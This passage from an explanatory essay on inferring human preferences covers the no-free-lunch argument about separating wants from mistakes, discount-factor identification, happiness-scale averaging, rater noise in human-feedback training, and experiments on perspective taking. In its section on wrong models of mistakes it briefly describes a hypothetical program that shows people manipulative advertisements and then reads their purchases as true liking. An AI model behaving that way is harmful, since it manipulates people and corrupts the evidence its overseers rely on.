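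People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If observers differ like this, the way one of them divides Mara's behaviour into wants and mistakes contains information about him as well as her.

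### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

Some readers have replied that this argument would also rule out physics. Physicists explain the universe with laws and starting conditions. A theorist could instead treat the universe's entire history as the starting conditions and have the laws do nothing. That explanation is also degenerate and only slightly longer than the shortest program for the history. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

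The same critics find a gap in the information argument. The sensible pair may be enormously complicated and still be the shortest way of producing Mara's behaviour. If her brain contains something like wants, and something like a method of pursuing them, the shortest program for her policy might consist of those two parts. Each degenerate pair would contain that program plus a few extra lines, so it would be slightly longer. The sensible pair does contain information that the behaviour lacks, but this does not make it more complex than the behaviour. The shortest program that prints a million sevens also contains information that the sevens lack, such as whether it counts up or down, yet the complexity of the string is by definition the length of that program.

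The critics are right about the gap, since Armstrong and Mindermann present the greater complexity of the sensible pair as a conjecture. The conjecture would be false if there were a short recipe for reading people's mistakes off their behaviour. They point out that people have searched for such a recipe for a very long time without success. This is some evidence that none exists, though the critics can answer that physicists have not finished their search either. A bigger doubt about the critics' hope is whether a brain divides into two such parts at all. If it has dozens of parts, somebody would still have to decide which of them count as wants.

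The comparison with physics is less convincing. A physicist can vary the starting conditions of an experiment and observe the results under the same laws, but nobody can change Mara's reward function while keeping her planner fixed. A bad cold might spoil the far café's coffee for her and keep her away, but an observer who says that the cold changed her reward function and not her planner is already assuming the split between the two that he was trying to discover.

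The sign reversal also matters more for Mara than it would in physics. If physicists agreed to call electrons positive and protons negative, all their predictions would stay the same. But someone who wants to help Mara acts on her reward function without her planner, so if he has the sign reversed, he sends her to the wrong café. Occam's razor does not settle the sign either. A critic could say that it slightly favours the original pair because the reversed one has two extra minus signs, but the reversed pair can be written without them. A program that looks for the smallest number in a list is no longer than one that looks for the largest, and a table of penalties is no longer than a table of rewards. This problem therefore remains even if the critics are right about everything else.

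Simplicity is still useful to an observer who has already assumed something about the planner. A man might give little to charity, give it where people can see him, and pick charities that do little good. An observer could suppose that he wants to help the poor and explain each oddity separately, or suppose more simply that he wants people to think he helps the poor. Many observers would accept the second explanation because it is simpler, and they may be right. But both explanations assume that the man does roughly what gets him what he wants. That assumption about the planner is why Occam's razor helps the observer choose a reward function here.

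### Normative assumptions

The observer has to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which wants are likely, or about what counts as a mistake, that cannot be learned from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann, who use this term, reason that people must share many of these assumptions because they often agree about what others want. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, gives examples such as "people are at least weakly rational" and the judgment that anchoring is a bias. He also says the theorem is not a reason for radical scepticism about what other people want. It shows that the observer needs some assumptions, but leaves open whether that means five or five million.

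In Armstrong's optimistic case, programmers label a few examples of preferences and biases, and the program learns the difference and can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. Without those first examples, it could treat a psychology paper as just more human behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic case, a few examples are not enough, because preferences and biases do not form two separate kinds. He thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one saw it coming. It is hard to say whether someone who enjoys wine more from an expensive-looking bottle is making a mistake or has a taste for expensive-looking bottles.

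Looking inside the person's head might reduce the number of assumptions the observer needs. Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice's poker hand and imagine reading the procedure she follows. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* half, she wants Bob. This would settle what she wants if the observer knew which part of the procedure represented her chance of winning. He might rely on variable names to identify that part in a computer program, but a brain has no variable names.

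### Patience and taste in economics

Economists met a narrower version of this problem much earlier, when trying to infer the discount factor, their measure of how patient a person is. As Abbring (2020) explains, choices do not reveal the discount factor without further assumptions, a result that goes back to Rust in 1994 and to *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002). Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) credit Charles Manski with a similar point from 1993, that an economist who assumes no particular form for people's payoffs cannot work out both the payoffs and the discount factor.

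Suppose that the marathon runner's discomfort on a cold morning's run is c, and that the fitness she gains is worth 10 to her on race day, a month later. If her monthly discount factor is δ (delta), running is better than staying in bed by 10δ − c. She runs on 73% of mornings, which under the softmax rule with β at 1 means that running is better by 1. She might mind the cold moderately (c = 4) and care only half as much about next month as about today (δ = 0.5), or she might hate the cold (c = 8) and be patient (δ = 0.9). Both explanations fit equally well, so how often she runs can't settle which is right.

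Economists usually deal with this by fixing the discount factor in advance. Another approach is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that something affects the person's future payoffs without affecting her present ones. Abbring (2016), in *Identifying the Discount Factor*, describes a restriction of this kind that Magnac and Thesmar used. For the runner, the observer could assume that cold mornings are equally unpleasant however far off the race is. Say that two months before the race she ran on only 52% of mornings, so that running was better by about 0.1. This gives him two equations:

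10δ − c = 1

10δ² − c = 0.1

Subtracting the second from the first gives 10δ(1 − δ) = 0.9, so δ is either 0.9 or 0.1. The unpleasantness of each run is 8 if δ is 0.9 and zero if δ is 0.1. The observer therefore knows that she is either patient and hates running in the cold, or very impatient and doesn't mind it. Abbring shows that, in general, an exclusion restriction need not leave a single answer, contrary to what many economists had supposed. The restriction can still turn out to be wrong. In this example 10δ(1 − δ) is never more than 2.5, so if the two months had differed by 3, the observer would have known that one of his assumptions was false.

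The runner's rating of 2 out of 10 for a winter run would be evidence that she is the patient woman, but the rating is not part of her behaviour. The economists' problem is also easier, because they assume that she is pursuing her own payoffs and ask only how she weighs the present against the future. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. Without it, even her choices at every possible distance from the race would not be enough to settle what she wants.

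### When the observer has the wrong model of mistakes

In practice an observer picks a planner and hopes that it is close enough. Some errors in the planner do little damage at first. Suppose Mara goes to the far café four days out of five, the extra walk costs her 1, and her true β is 1. The softmax rule then implies that the far café is better for her by 1.39 overall, so its coffee must be better by 2.39. An observer who overestimates her consistency and sets β to 3 still ranks the two cafés correctly, but he concludes that the far café is better by only 0.46 and its coffee by 1.46.

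Then roadworks lengthen the walk, which now takes 2 off the far café's value to her. The far café is still better for her by 0.39, and she goes there about 60% of the time. The observer calculates that it is now worse by 0.54 and expects her there only 17% of the time. If he were ordering for her, he would switch to the near café, which she likes less. He can correct this mistake by watching her after the roadworks start, because only β = 1 fits her choices at both distances.

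A systematic mistake is harder to correct. Mara might go to the far café four days out of five from habit, even though the near one is better for her by 1, everything included. The observer allows only for random error, with β at 1, and at first thinks it equally likely that either café is better for her by 1. Each trip to the far café again multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7, and each trip to the near one divides them by as much. After one working week he puts the odds at about 20 to 1 in favour of the wrong café, and after two weeks at about 400 to 1. Her habit biases his estimate in the same direction every week, so he becomes more confident but no more accurate.

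Such an observer can also create the evidence that misleads him. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a program that shows people manipulative advertisements, then infers from their purchases that they really like the product. One remedy is to learn the planner from data instead of fixing it in advance. They call one such attempt promising. Its program starts by assuming that people err at random, then adapts to fit someone who errs systematically. The researchers behind it still had to assume that the person's true planner was not far from the starting point.

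### What researchers have tried adding

Some people make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like, as when a film fan tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer while someone is still learning. They first assume only that the person learns to choose well, so that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn her favourite option but, in general, nothing else about her preferences. If someone orders a flat white every day, her orders don't show whether she finds the other drinks nearly as good or undrinkable.

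Abdel Sadek and colleagues infer more from behaviour by assuming that the person follows the softmax rule on her current estimates, and that these estimates approach the truth. Once she has tried every option, the observer can infer how much she values each one from how often she picks it, and his average error shrinks as he sees more choices. This works because she sometimes chooses badly, but makes the worst choices least often. However, the calculation divides by β, so a wrong β distorts the answer, as it did for Mara. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that the softmax rule does not capture the limits of human reasoning, since a person could follow it perfectly only if she had estimated the value of every option perfectly.

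*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) argues that an AI system's behaviour in the environment where it learned may not show what it would do elsewhere. This holds even if the system maximises expected utility, the observer can see this utility, and the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment. In the paper's example, a medical system has learned how two treatments work on ordinary patients, and doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model of the disease that the system might have learned, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these new patients and the second in 80%. Under another, the figures are 80% and 40%. Both models fit everything the observer has seen, so he can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

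The observer does learn something, because the evidence narrows the range of the second treatment's advantage, as the system values it, from between -1 and 1 to between -0.4 and 0.8. But if he knows only that conditions have changed, and not how, he can't rule out any choice. Nor can he if the utility he sees may be unrelated to what the system is actually pursuing. An observer of people is normally in this position, since their utility is what he wants to find out.

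de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from wants that the observer already knows. His assumption is that people value many things as means to other things, and do so sensibly given their beliefs. This would explain how he can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The cousin presumably cares about staying healthy, and a scorpion would threaten that.

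In the simplest case, the value of a means is the difference it makes to the chance of the end, multiplied by how much the end matters. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and avoiding flu is worth 50 to her. The vaccination is then worth 3 to her, and she should want it if the trouble of getting it matters less to her than that. An observer can work this out without having seen her seek a vaccination. De Font-Reaulx offers a philosophical argument and no experiment, but the idea is plausible. It also applies to wants that a person has never had occasion to act on.

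De Font-Reaulx suggests that an observer who sees Miriam getting a flu shot can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. But she may be getting the shot because her employer insists. And even if she badly wants to avoid flu, the observer would be wrong to predict that she wants the vaccine if she believes it doesn't work.

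## What do people's reports of their wants and feelings add?

An observer who sees Miriam getting a flu shot could ask her why. If she answers that her employer insists, he has learned something that years of watching her might not have shown him. He can also ask what she believes about the vaccine, what she would do if the rule changed, and how the injection felt.

Miriam's answers are also behaviour. A complete list of what she would do in every situation includes what she would say to anyone who asked, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers her words too. She could be someone who always states the opposite of what she wants. To learn anything from her answers, the observer has to make an assumption most people would accept, that what people say about themselves depends at least roughly on what is true of them.

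Given this assumption, people's words are evidence like any other. When Mara walked to the far café, though the extra walk lowered her utility by 1, the observer's probability that she much prefers its coffee rose to 0.73. Suppose he then asks her why she went there, and she says the coffee is better. If she would say this 90% of the time when it was her real reason and 30% of the time when it wasn't, her answer multiplies the odds by three and raises his probability to 0.89. If she would say it either way, to avoid talking about her former boyfriend, his probability stays at 0.73.

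He also has to notice whether she is reporting a want or a feeling.

### Utility in decisions and utility in experience

Economists use "utility" for the weight an outcome has in someone's decisions, which they infer from that person's choices. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in 1789, used the word for pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the first decision utility and the second experienced utility, and argue that the two can differ. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. His choices reveal no preference, but his gasp when shocked shows that one toaster is much worse for him to use.

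Ordinary memory also loses information. Kahneman and his colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 people twice held a hand in painfully cold water. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial added another 30 seconds to this, during which the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 69% chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more.

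Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its end, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. Most participants felt the pain ease in the last 30 seconds of the long trial, and on a scale from 0 to 14 their ratings averaged 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. Suppose the pain stayed at 8.5 for the first minute and then fell evenly to 4.4. The peak-end average is 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one, so people would remember the long one as less bad. But the total pain, summed over each second, is 510 for the short trial and about 704 for the long one.

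Kahneman and colleagues defend adding up as the right way to measure the total. They derive this from assumptions including that adding a neutral period to an episode makes it neither better nor worse, and that making one moment more pleasant never makes the whole episode worse. Adding the raw ratings also requires the strong assumption that the step from 4 to 5 on a pain scale means as much as the step from 8 to 9.

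The same pattern appeared among patients in a Toronto hospital who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later overall ratings correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with the length of the procedure. An observer who asks about a feeling will therefore get different answers during the experience and after it.

What people say they want can depend on the question in the same way. When researchers described a long and a short trial side by side, people almost always chose the short one. So the majority who chose the long trial after experiencing both probably didn't want extra pain. They were comparing two memories, one of which was misleading.

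These episodes were brief and people only sat or lay there, so the results may not extend to a holiday or a marriage. Kahneman and colleagues also recommend using experienced utility only where someone has already judged that pleasure and pain are what matter, a judgement that is easier to accept for a colonoscopy than for marathon training.

### Do people choose what they think will make them happier?

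Economists who use happiness surveys to estimate what people want often assume that people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this by asking people about both their choices and their expected happiness. The 2,699 respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a representative US telephone survey, and 633 Cornell University students. Each considered one or more hypothetical choices from a set of 13. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6. Most respondents said which job they thought they would choose and also which would give them a happier life.

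The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. The disagreements mostly went one way, so they were not just slips. Among students who expected one job to make them happier than the other, 24% gave conflicting answers, and nearly all of these expected to be happier with more sleep but would choose the job that paid more. The disagreements leaned towards money in all seven scenarios where one option offered more of it. Conflicts were more common when students chose between following their interests and a practical career, with 35% saying they would take the practical career although they expected to be happier following their interests. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% gave conflicting answers, in no particular direction.

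To find out what else the students wanted, Benjamin and colleagues had them compare the options on eleven other things, including health, romance and fun. Of these, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status best explained the choices that expected happiness did not. Expected happiness still mattered far more than any of them. A one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a 0.46-point rise in how firmly the student would choose the option, on a six-point scale. The same rise in purpose went with an increase of 0.12 points, compared with 0.08 for both control and family happiness, and 0.06 for status. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven raised this only to 41%.

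Expected happiness is therefore a good guide to what people say they would choose, but an adviser who relied on it alone would underestimate how often they would choose the higher-paying option. The size of the gap is less certain, because asking someone both questions may encourage her to give different answers. When Benjamin and colleagues compared people who had answered only one question each, the average gap fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. The ratings of purpose and status may also be partly justifications, since a student who has already decided on the practical career has a reason to find purpose in it.

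### What a rating means

When the runner rates her run 2 out of 10, the observer doesn't know what kind of run she would rate 1. Another runner who felt the same might say 4 because she saves the lowest numbers for broken bones. Comparing one person's ratings over time avoids this problem, but only if she keeps using the numbers the same way.

Kahneman and colleagues think that people's scales are fairly similar, and note that colonoscopy patients' ratings during the procedure predicted their ratings afterwards, even across different patients. But a patient who tends to give high numbers will do so both times, which could produce much of the correlation without any shared scale. Their better evidence comes from 53 patients who gave no ratings during the procedure. An observer estimated their discomfort instead, and these estimates predicted the patients' own later ratings about as well, with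 a correlation of 0.71.

People also adapt to their circumstances, though to some much more than to others. Someone who keeps one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer one will eventually report that both hands feel neither hot nor cold. Her report is accurate, but an observer can no longer learn from it that the pails differ. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman found that 22 lottery winners rated their present happiness at an average of 4.00 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.82 for a comparison group. A group of 29 people paralysed in accidents averaged 2.96, which is clearly lower but still above the middle of the scale. The study did not follow anyone over time, so it could not show how far each person had adapted. Richard Lucas (2007) used surveys that followed people in Germany and Britain for years, and found that those who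 became disabled lost life satisfaction and recovered little of it.

When ratings recover, the person may really feel better, or she may now be comparing herself with different people or with worse days. The same doubt arises when patients rate an illness as less bad than healthy people do. Suppose the runner gives her cold mornings a 5 by February. She may have stopped minding the cold, or she may be comparing these runs with worse ones in January. Even if she does feel better, she may still prefer warm mornings.

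Predictions of feelings add a further source of error, because the person has to imagine a life she hasn't had yet. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after a decision about tenure, a permanent post. The academics expected the decision to affect their happiness much more than it seemed to have affected people who had already been through it. Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) replied that part of such errors comes from the wording of the questions. People who predict how they will feel "about" an event are thinking about the event, whereas people who later report how they feel in general may be thinking about something else. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson rejected this explanation, but the two sets of ratings may still measure different things.

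Other people's reports can help us predict what we will enjoy. In 2009, Gilbert and others found that women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date more accurately from another woman's rating of the same man than from his photograph and profile. The women had expected the photograph and profile to be more useful.

### Can averages of happiness ratings rank two groups?

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, object to happiness researchers' common practice of averaging the ratings of two groups and calling the group with the higher average happier. The answers on a happiness scale are ordered, but nobody knows how far apart they are.

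Suppose two groups of ten people are asked how happy they are, and each person can answer "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". Everyone in group A says "pretty happy". In group B, four people say "not too happy" and six say "very happy". If the answers score 1, 2 and 3, group A averages 2.0 and group B averages 2.2, so B looks happier. But if the real levels of happiness behind the answers are 1, 6 and 7, A averages 6.0 and B averages 4.6. Both sets of numbers fit the order of the answers, and we can't tell from the answers which set is right.

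The problem remains even when one group gives higher answers throughout. Suppose half of group A say they are "pretty happy" and half "very happy", while in group B 60% say "pretty happy" and 40% "very happy". Any scoring that ranks "very happy" above "pretty happy" will put A ahead. But people who give the same answer need not be equally happy. If the "pretty happy" people are at 5 in both groups, but the "very happy" people are at 7 in group A and 10 in group B, then A averages 6 and B averages 7. Bond and Lang show that different assumptions about how underlying happiness is distributed could reverse several prominent findings about happiness.

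One reply is to compare medians. If we line up the members of each group from least to most happy, the people in the middle say "pretty happy" in the first group A and "very happy" in the first group B, and stretching the scale cannot change that. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2022) recommend this approach. It only partly answers the original question, because the median ignores how miserable the four unhappy people in group B are.

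Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik reply that many reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly. The degree of unevenness required depends on the data. In the first example, A overtakes B if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than one and a half times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", which is easy to believe. If only one person in group B were "not too happy" and the other nine "very happy", the lower step would have to be more than nine times as large as the upper one.

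Others have looked for evidence outside the ratings. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) used surveys that followed people in three countries, and found that the lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it later. The relationship was fairly close to a straight line, as one would expect if people treat the steps on the scale as roughly equal. But the chance of leaving need not rise evenly with unhappiness, so this does not prove that they do. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer (2023) used the time people take to answer. Somebody far above the boundary between two answers should choose faster than somebody close to it, so response times can reveal differences among people who give the same answer. They rejected the usual statistical assumptions in some cases, but their results broadly supported the conclusions that researchers draw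 from those assumptions.

Bond and Lang are right that ratings alone don't establish a ranking of averages. The replies suggest that many rankings hold under reasonable assumptions, but researchers have to state those assumptions and check them for each comparison.

### Wants that cost nothing to state

Asking people what they want, instead of how they feel, avoids some of these difficulties and lets the observer ask about options they have never had. But people usually lose nothing by giving a careless or flattering answer. Mara may say that she would pay £6 for a bag of the far café's beans and then, at the counter, refuse to pay more than £4. Economists call this hypothetical bias. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) pooled 28 studies that measured hypothetical and actual payments in the same way. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, though it was much higher in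 some cases. An earlier review by John List and Craig Gallet (2001) estimated that people overstated their payments by a factor of about three on average.

If Mara overstates everything by half, an observer can still learn from her answers that she wants the beans more than a new mug, though he will overestimate how much she would pay for them. But people may exaggerate some things more than others. If she overstates her donations to charity by more than her spending on coffee, he may also misjudge which she values more.

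A person may also have no preference to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave such unrelated answers that they seemed to have no opinion on it. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who rate the answers of language models can likewise have no preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program learns to predict such ratings, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the program scores highly. Ratings that express no preference add noise to this training.

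Ghafouri and her or his colleagues distinguish a missing attitude from a preference that someone constructs on the spot.

One person rated the same exchange, in which a user typed a greeting and the model offered to help, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is hard to see what preference could explain these ratings. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the rating may depend on which impression the rater forms first. We can still learn something about what a person cares about from a preference constructed in this way, but not from a rating with no attitude behind it.

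Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as missing attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts don't show how common either problem is, because they chose only cases with conflicting ratings, and inattention could explain some of the cases. A second dataset gives a better idea of how often ratings shift. When people rated harmful requests that had the same meaning but different wording, 29% of 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

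Consistent ratings don't guarantee that raters are answering the same question, either. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both could rate consistently, but the average of their ratings would not reflect what either of them meant.

An unstable answer can also come from a real preference between close options. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when more considerations conflicted. The softmax rule predicts this. But some participants also seemed to rely on fewer considerations as the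 sessions went on. They may have settled on a principle, or they may have been getting tired of the task.

### When words and choices disagree

Two studies from 2026 show how hard it is to interpret a gap between what people say and what they choose. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked when people want an AI program to draft an email for them. Fifty people who handle email at work each compared 15 pairs of written scenarios and picked the one in each pair where they would rather have help. The scenarios differed in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Participants then ranked these four factors by how much they mattered. They ranked urgency first, but across the 16 scenarios urgency did not correlate with their choices, while effort did, with a correlation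 of about 0.60.

Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices. A rule that weighted the factors according to the participants' rankings was right 57.7% of the time, slightly worse than a rule that weighted them all equally (58.9%). A rule based on the correlations was right 61.3% of the time. They conclude that designers should learn from what users do rather than what they say about themselves.

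The evidence is too weak for such general advice. Urgency and effort had almost the same average rank, 2.06 and 2.18, yet the first rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort only 30%. The third rule had an advantage because it used correlations from the same experiment. Urgency could also matter to individuals but have no average effect, if some people want help with urgent emails and others would rather write those themselves. Participants chose between written scenarios and didn't send any emails. Such choices are themselves a way of stating a preference, so the study mostly shows that people can report what they would want in a particular case better than they can explain why.

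Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, came closer to observing behaviour. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight social media posts and react to them as they normally would. The participants then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they would like in an ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources than to posts from unreliable ones, but they had engaged with both about equally.

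The final sample was only 20 people, and Kim and colleagues had deliberately left out four others who showed no gap. They also defined a gap generously, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality type of post and gave that type one coin or none. Ten coins among eight posts is only 1.25 each, so a person who wanted a little of everything could easily qualify. The study is more useful for what the participants said about the gap. One had liked a conspiracy theory post and then received many unwanted posts like it.

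An observer can take such a gap to mean that the person's words are mistaken. Lai and colleagues suggest that "I need help with urgent emails" sounds more professional than "I need help with emails that are hard work", and that urgent emails are easier to remember. Similarly, a young man who gives his coins to science news may be describing the person he would like to be, in which case his clicks are better evidence of what he wants.

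The mistake may instead be in the behaviour. Kim and colleagues had told people to react instinctively and put a timer on the screen, a method better suited to finding out what catches people's attention than what they value. Economists usually prefer to study real choices, but Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that a person's own report may be more informative when temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family distorts what she does. For example, a smoker may give in to temptation but regret every cigarette.

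Sometimes neither is mistaken. The young man may enjoy an outrageous post for ten seconds and still prefer a feed without it, much as the runner hates the run and wants to finish it. His click then reflects his enjoyment of the post, while his coins reflect the kind of feed he prefers.

More evidence can help the observer choose between these readings. If the young man blocks the accounts he keeps clicking on, he is giving something up to act on his words, as Beth did when she took the long way round to avoid the donuts. If he praises science news only when a researcher is listening, his words deserve less weight. Knowing what he believes also helps. Kim and colleagues asked participants to put together a feed for an imaginary user. Two participants wanted the feed to be educational and trustworthy, but they didn't know which news sources were reliable and chose a lot of attention-grabbing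 posts. Someone who saw only those posts would conclude that they valued controversy.

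## Does an observer learn more from the situation, from expressions or from asking?

An observer who wants to know how much Mara likes the far café's coffee could taste it himself, watch her face while she drinks it, or ask her. Psychologists compare these sources by giving observers different evidence about the same people. The people rate what they feel or prefer, and the observers guess the ratings. An observer could therefore guess every rating correctly and still be wrong about someone who misreports what she wants.

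### Seeing what someone saw, or seeing their face

Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017), in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, had observers predict other people's feelings. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Understand Others’ Minds, ‘Being’ Them Beats Reading Them* describes the method. Twelve people looked at 50 pictures, ranging from very unpleasant to pleasant, and rated how each one made them feel while a webcam filmed their faces. Another 73 people then predicted the ratings, some from the pictures, some from the films of the faces, and some from both.

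Predictors who saw the pictures were much more accurate than those who saw only the faces. Chicago Booth Review's *Understanding Other People Requires ‘Being’ Them, Not Reading Them* (2017) reports that they were more accurate 92% of the time in one experiment, though this doesn't show by how much. Those who saw both were no more accurate than those who saw only the pictures. These results fit Adam Smith's view that sympathy comes more from the situation than from seeing the other person's emotion.

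The predictors didn't realize how much better the pictures were. When Zhou and colleagues let some of them choose between the pictures and the faces, only about half chose the pictures. In another experiment, people could choose again before every prediction, and they picked the pictures about 48% of the time.

In a fourth experiment, the people being filmed were told to make their reactions as expressive and readable as they could, in case the earlier films had shown only blank faces, which people often have when they look at a screen alone. The pictures still led to better predictions than the films did.

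In the last experiment, people estimated how they had felt when rating a set of pictures a month earlier. They either watched films of their own faces or looked at the pictures again. They expected the films to help more, but did better with the pictures. Unfamiliarity with the face is unlikely to explain this result, since the faces were their own. However, seeing a picture again may have reminded them of their earlier rating, an advantage a stranger would not have.

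Zhou and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how much a face reveals and underestimate how similarly people react to the same situation. They call looking at the pictures "simulation", because predictors could use their own reactions as a guide. If they did, they were projecting successfully. But a predictor who feels no fear at a photograph of a snarling dog can still apply a general theory of people and reason that most are afraid of snarling dogs. Both methods require the picture, so the experiments show that knowing the situation helps, but not how much of the benefit came from projection.

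### Imagining someone else's point of view

An observer who can't see what another person saw is often told to imagine it. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, asked 336 people whether this kind of perspective taking would make predictions more accurate on tests like those the researchers were about to run. About 68% thought it would, and the rest split almost equally between expecting worse predictions and expecting no difference.

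Eyal and colleagues then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, people judged strangers from photographs or short videos. Most of the tasks involved reading feelings, such as naming the emotion in a face or telling a real smile from a fake one, but one involved spotting lies. Some participants read instructions to imagine themselves in the other person's position, and a control group got no special instructions.

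On average the perspective takers did slightly worse than the control group, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individual scores vary). In the first experiment they identified 17.9 of 24 emotions correctly, compared with 19.1 for the control group. But the harm was not consistent. On a test with fake smiles, the perspective takers were clearly less accurate than the control group in one experiment and clearly more accurate in the next. In the test with lies, neither group did better than chance.

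The instruction did change how people thought, as they took longer and found the task harder. It also helped with a version of the Sally and Anne test, which Eyal and colleagues included in four of the experiments. A girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. In all four experiments, the perspective takers gave a lower probability to the red container, where they knew the violin was. In one experiment, the average was 28% with the instruction and 39% without it.

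This test differs from the others because the participants know what Vicki saw and what she missed. They only have to set aside their own knowledge to get the correct answer. Someone looking at a stranger's face can also set aside his own view, but he has nothing better to replace it with.

In the next nine experiments, participants made predictions about someone they knew or had just met, mostly about that person's preferences and opinions. They predicted how much a romantic partner would like activities such as bowling or doing the dishes, or how a stranger they had just chatted with would rate films, jokes or works of art. The perspective takers' errors were again slightly larger on average, but Eyal and colleagues found no reliable difference in the number of exact predictions or in the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. When they combined all 25 experiments, perspective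 taking reduced accuracy by 0.23 of a standard deviation.

People in the control groups were also trying to predict what somebody else thought or felt, and some must have imagined that person's view without being told to. The experiments therefore show only that telling people to try harder to imagine another person's view does not help, and considering other people may still be useful. Eyal and colleagues give the example of a politician about to propose a policy. Taking the voters' perspective might remind her of what she already knows about them.

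In seven of the experiments, Eyal and colleagues also gave some participants the opposite instruction, to assume that the other person saw things exactly as they did. These participants' predictions moved much closer to their own answers but did not become significantly less accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch, in which spouses would have predicted each other better if they had assumed they agreed about everything. An observer can rely less on his own views without becoming more accurate, because what he relies on instead may be no better.

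### Asking a partner

The last of the 25 experiments tested perspective getting, which here meant asking. Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. In each couple, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements came from an earlier survey that included both preferences, such as wanting to spend a year in London or Paris, and opinions on topics such as the police.

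Before predicting, some participants spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all the statements, or about only the odd-numbered or even-numbered ones. The partners answered in words, so these participants still had to work out which number their partner would choose. A control group used whatever strategy they thought best.

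| What the predictor did | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right | Confidence, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 | 7.30 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 | 7.05 |
| Asked about even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.43 | 14.45 | 7.00 |
| Asked about odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.35 | 13.53 | 6.65 |
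| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 | 7.55 |

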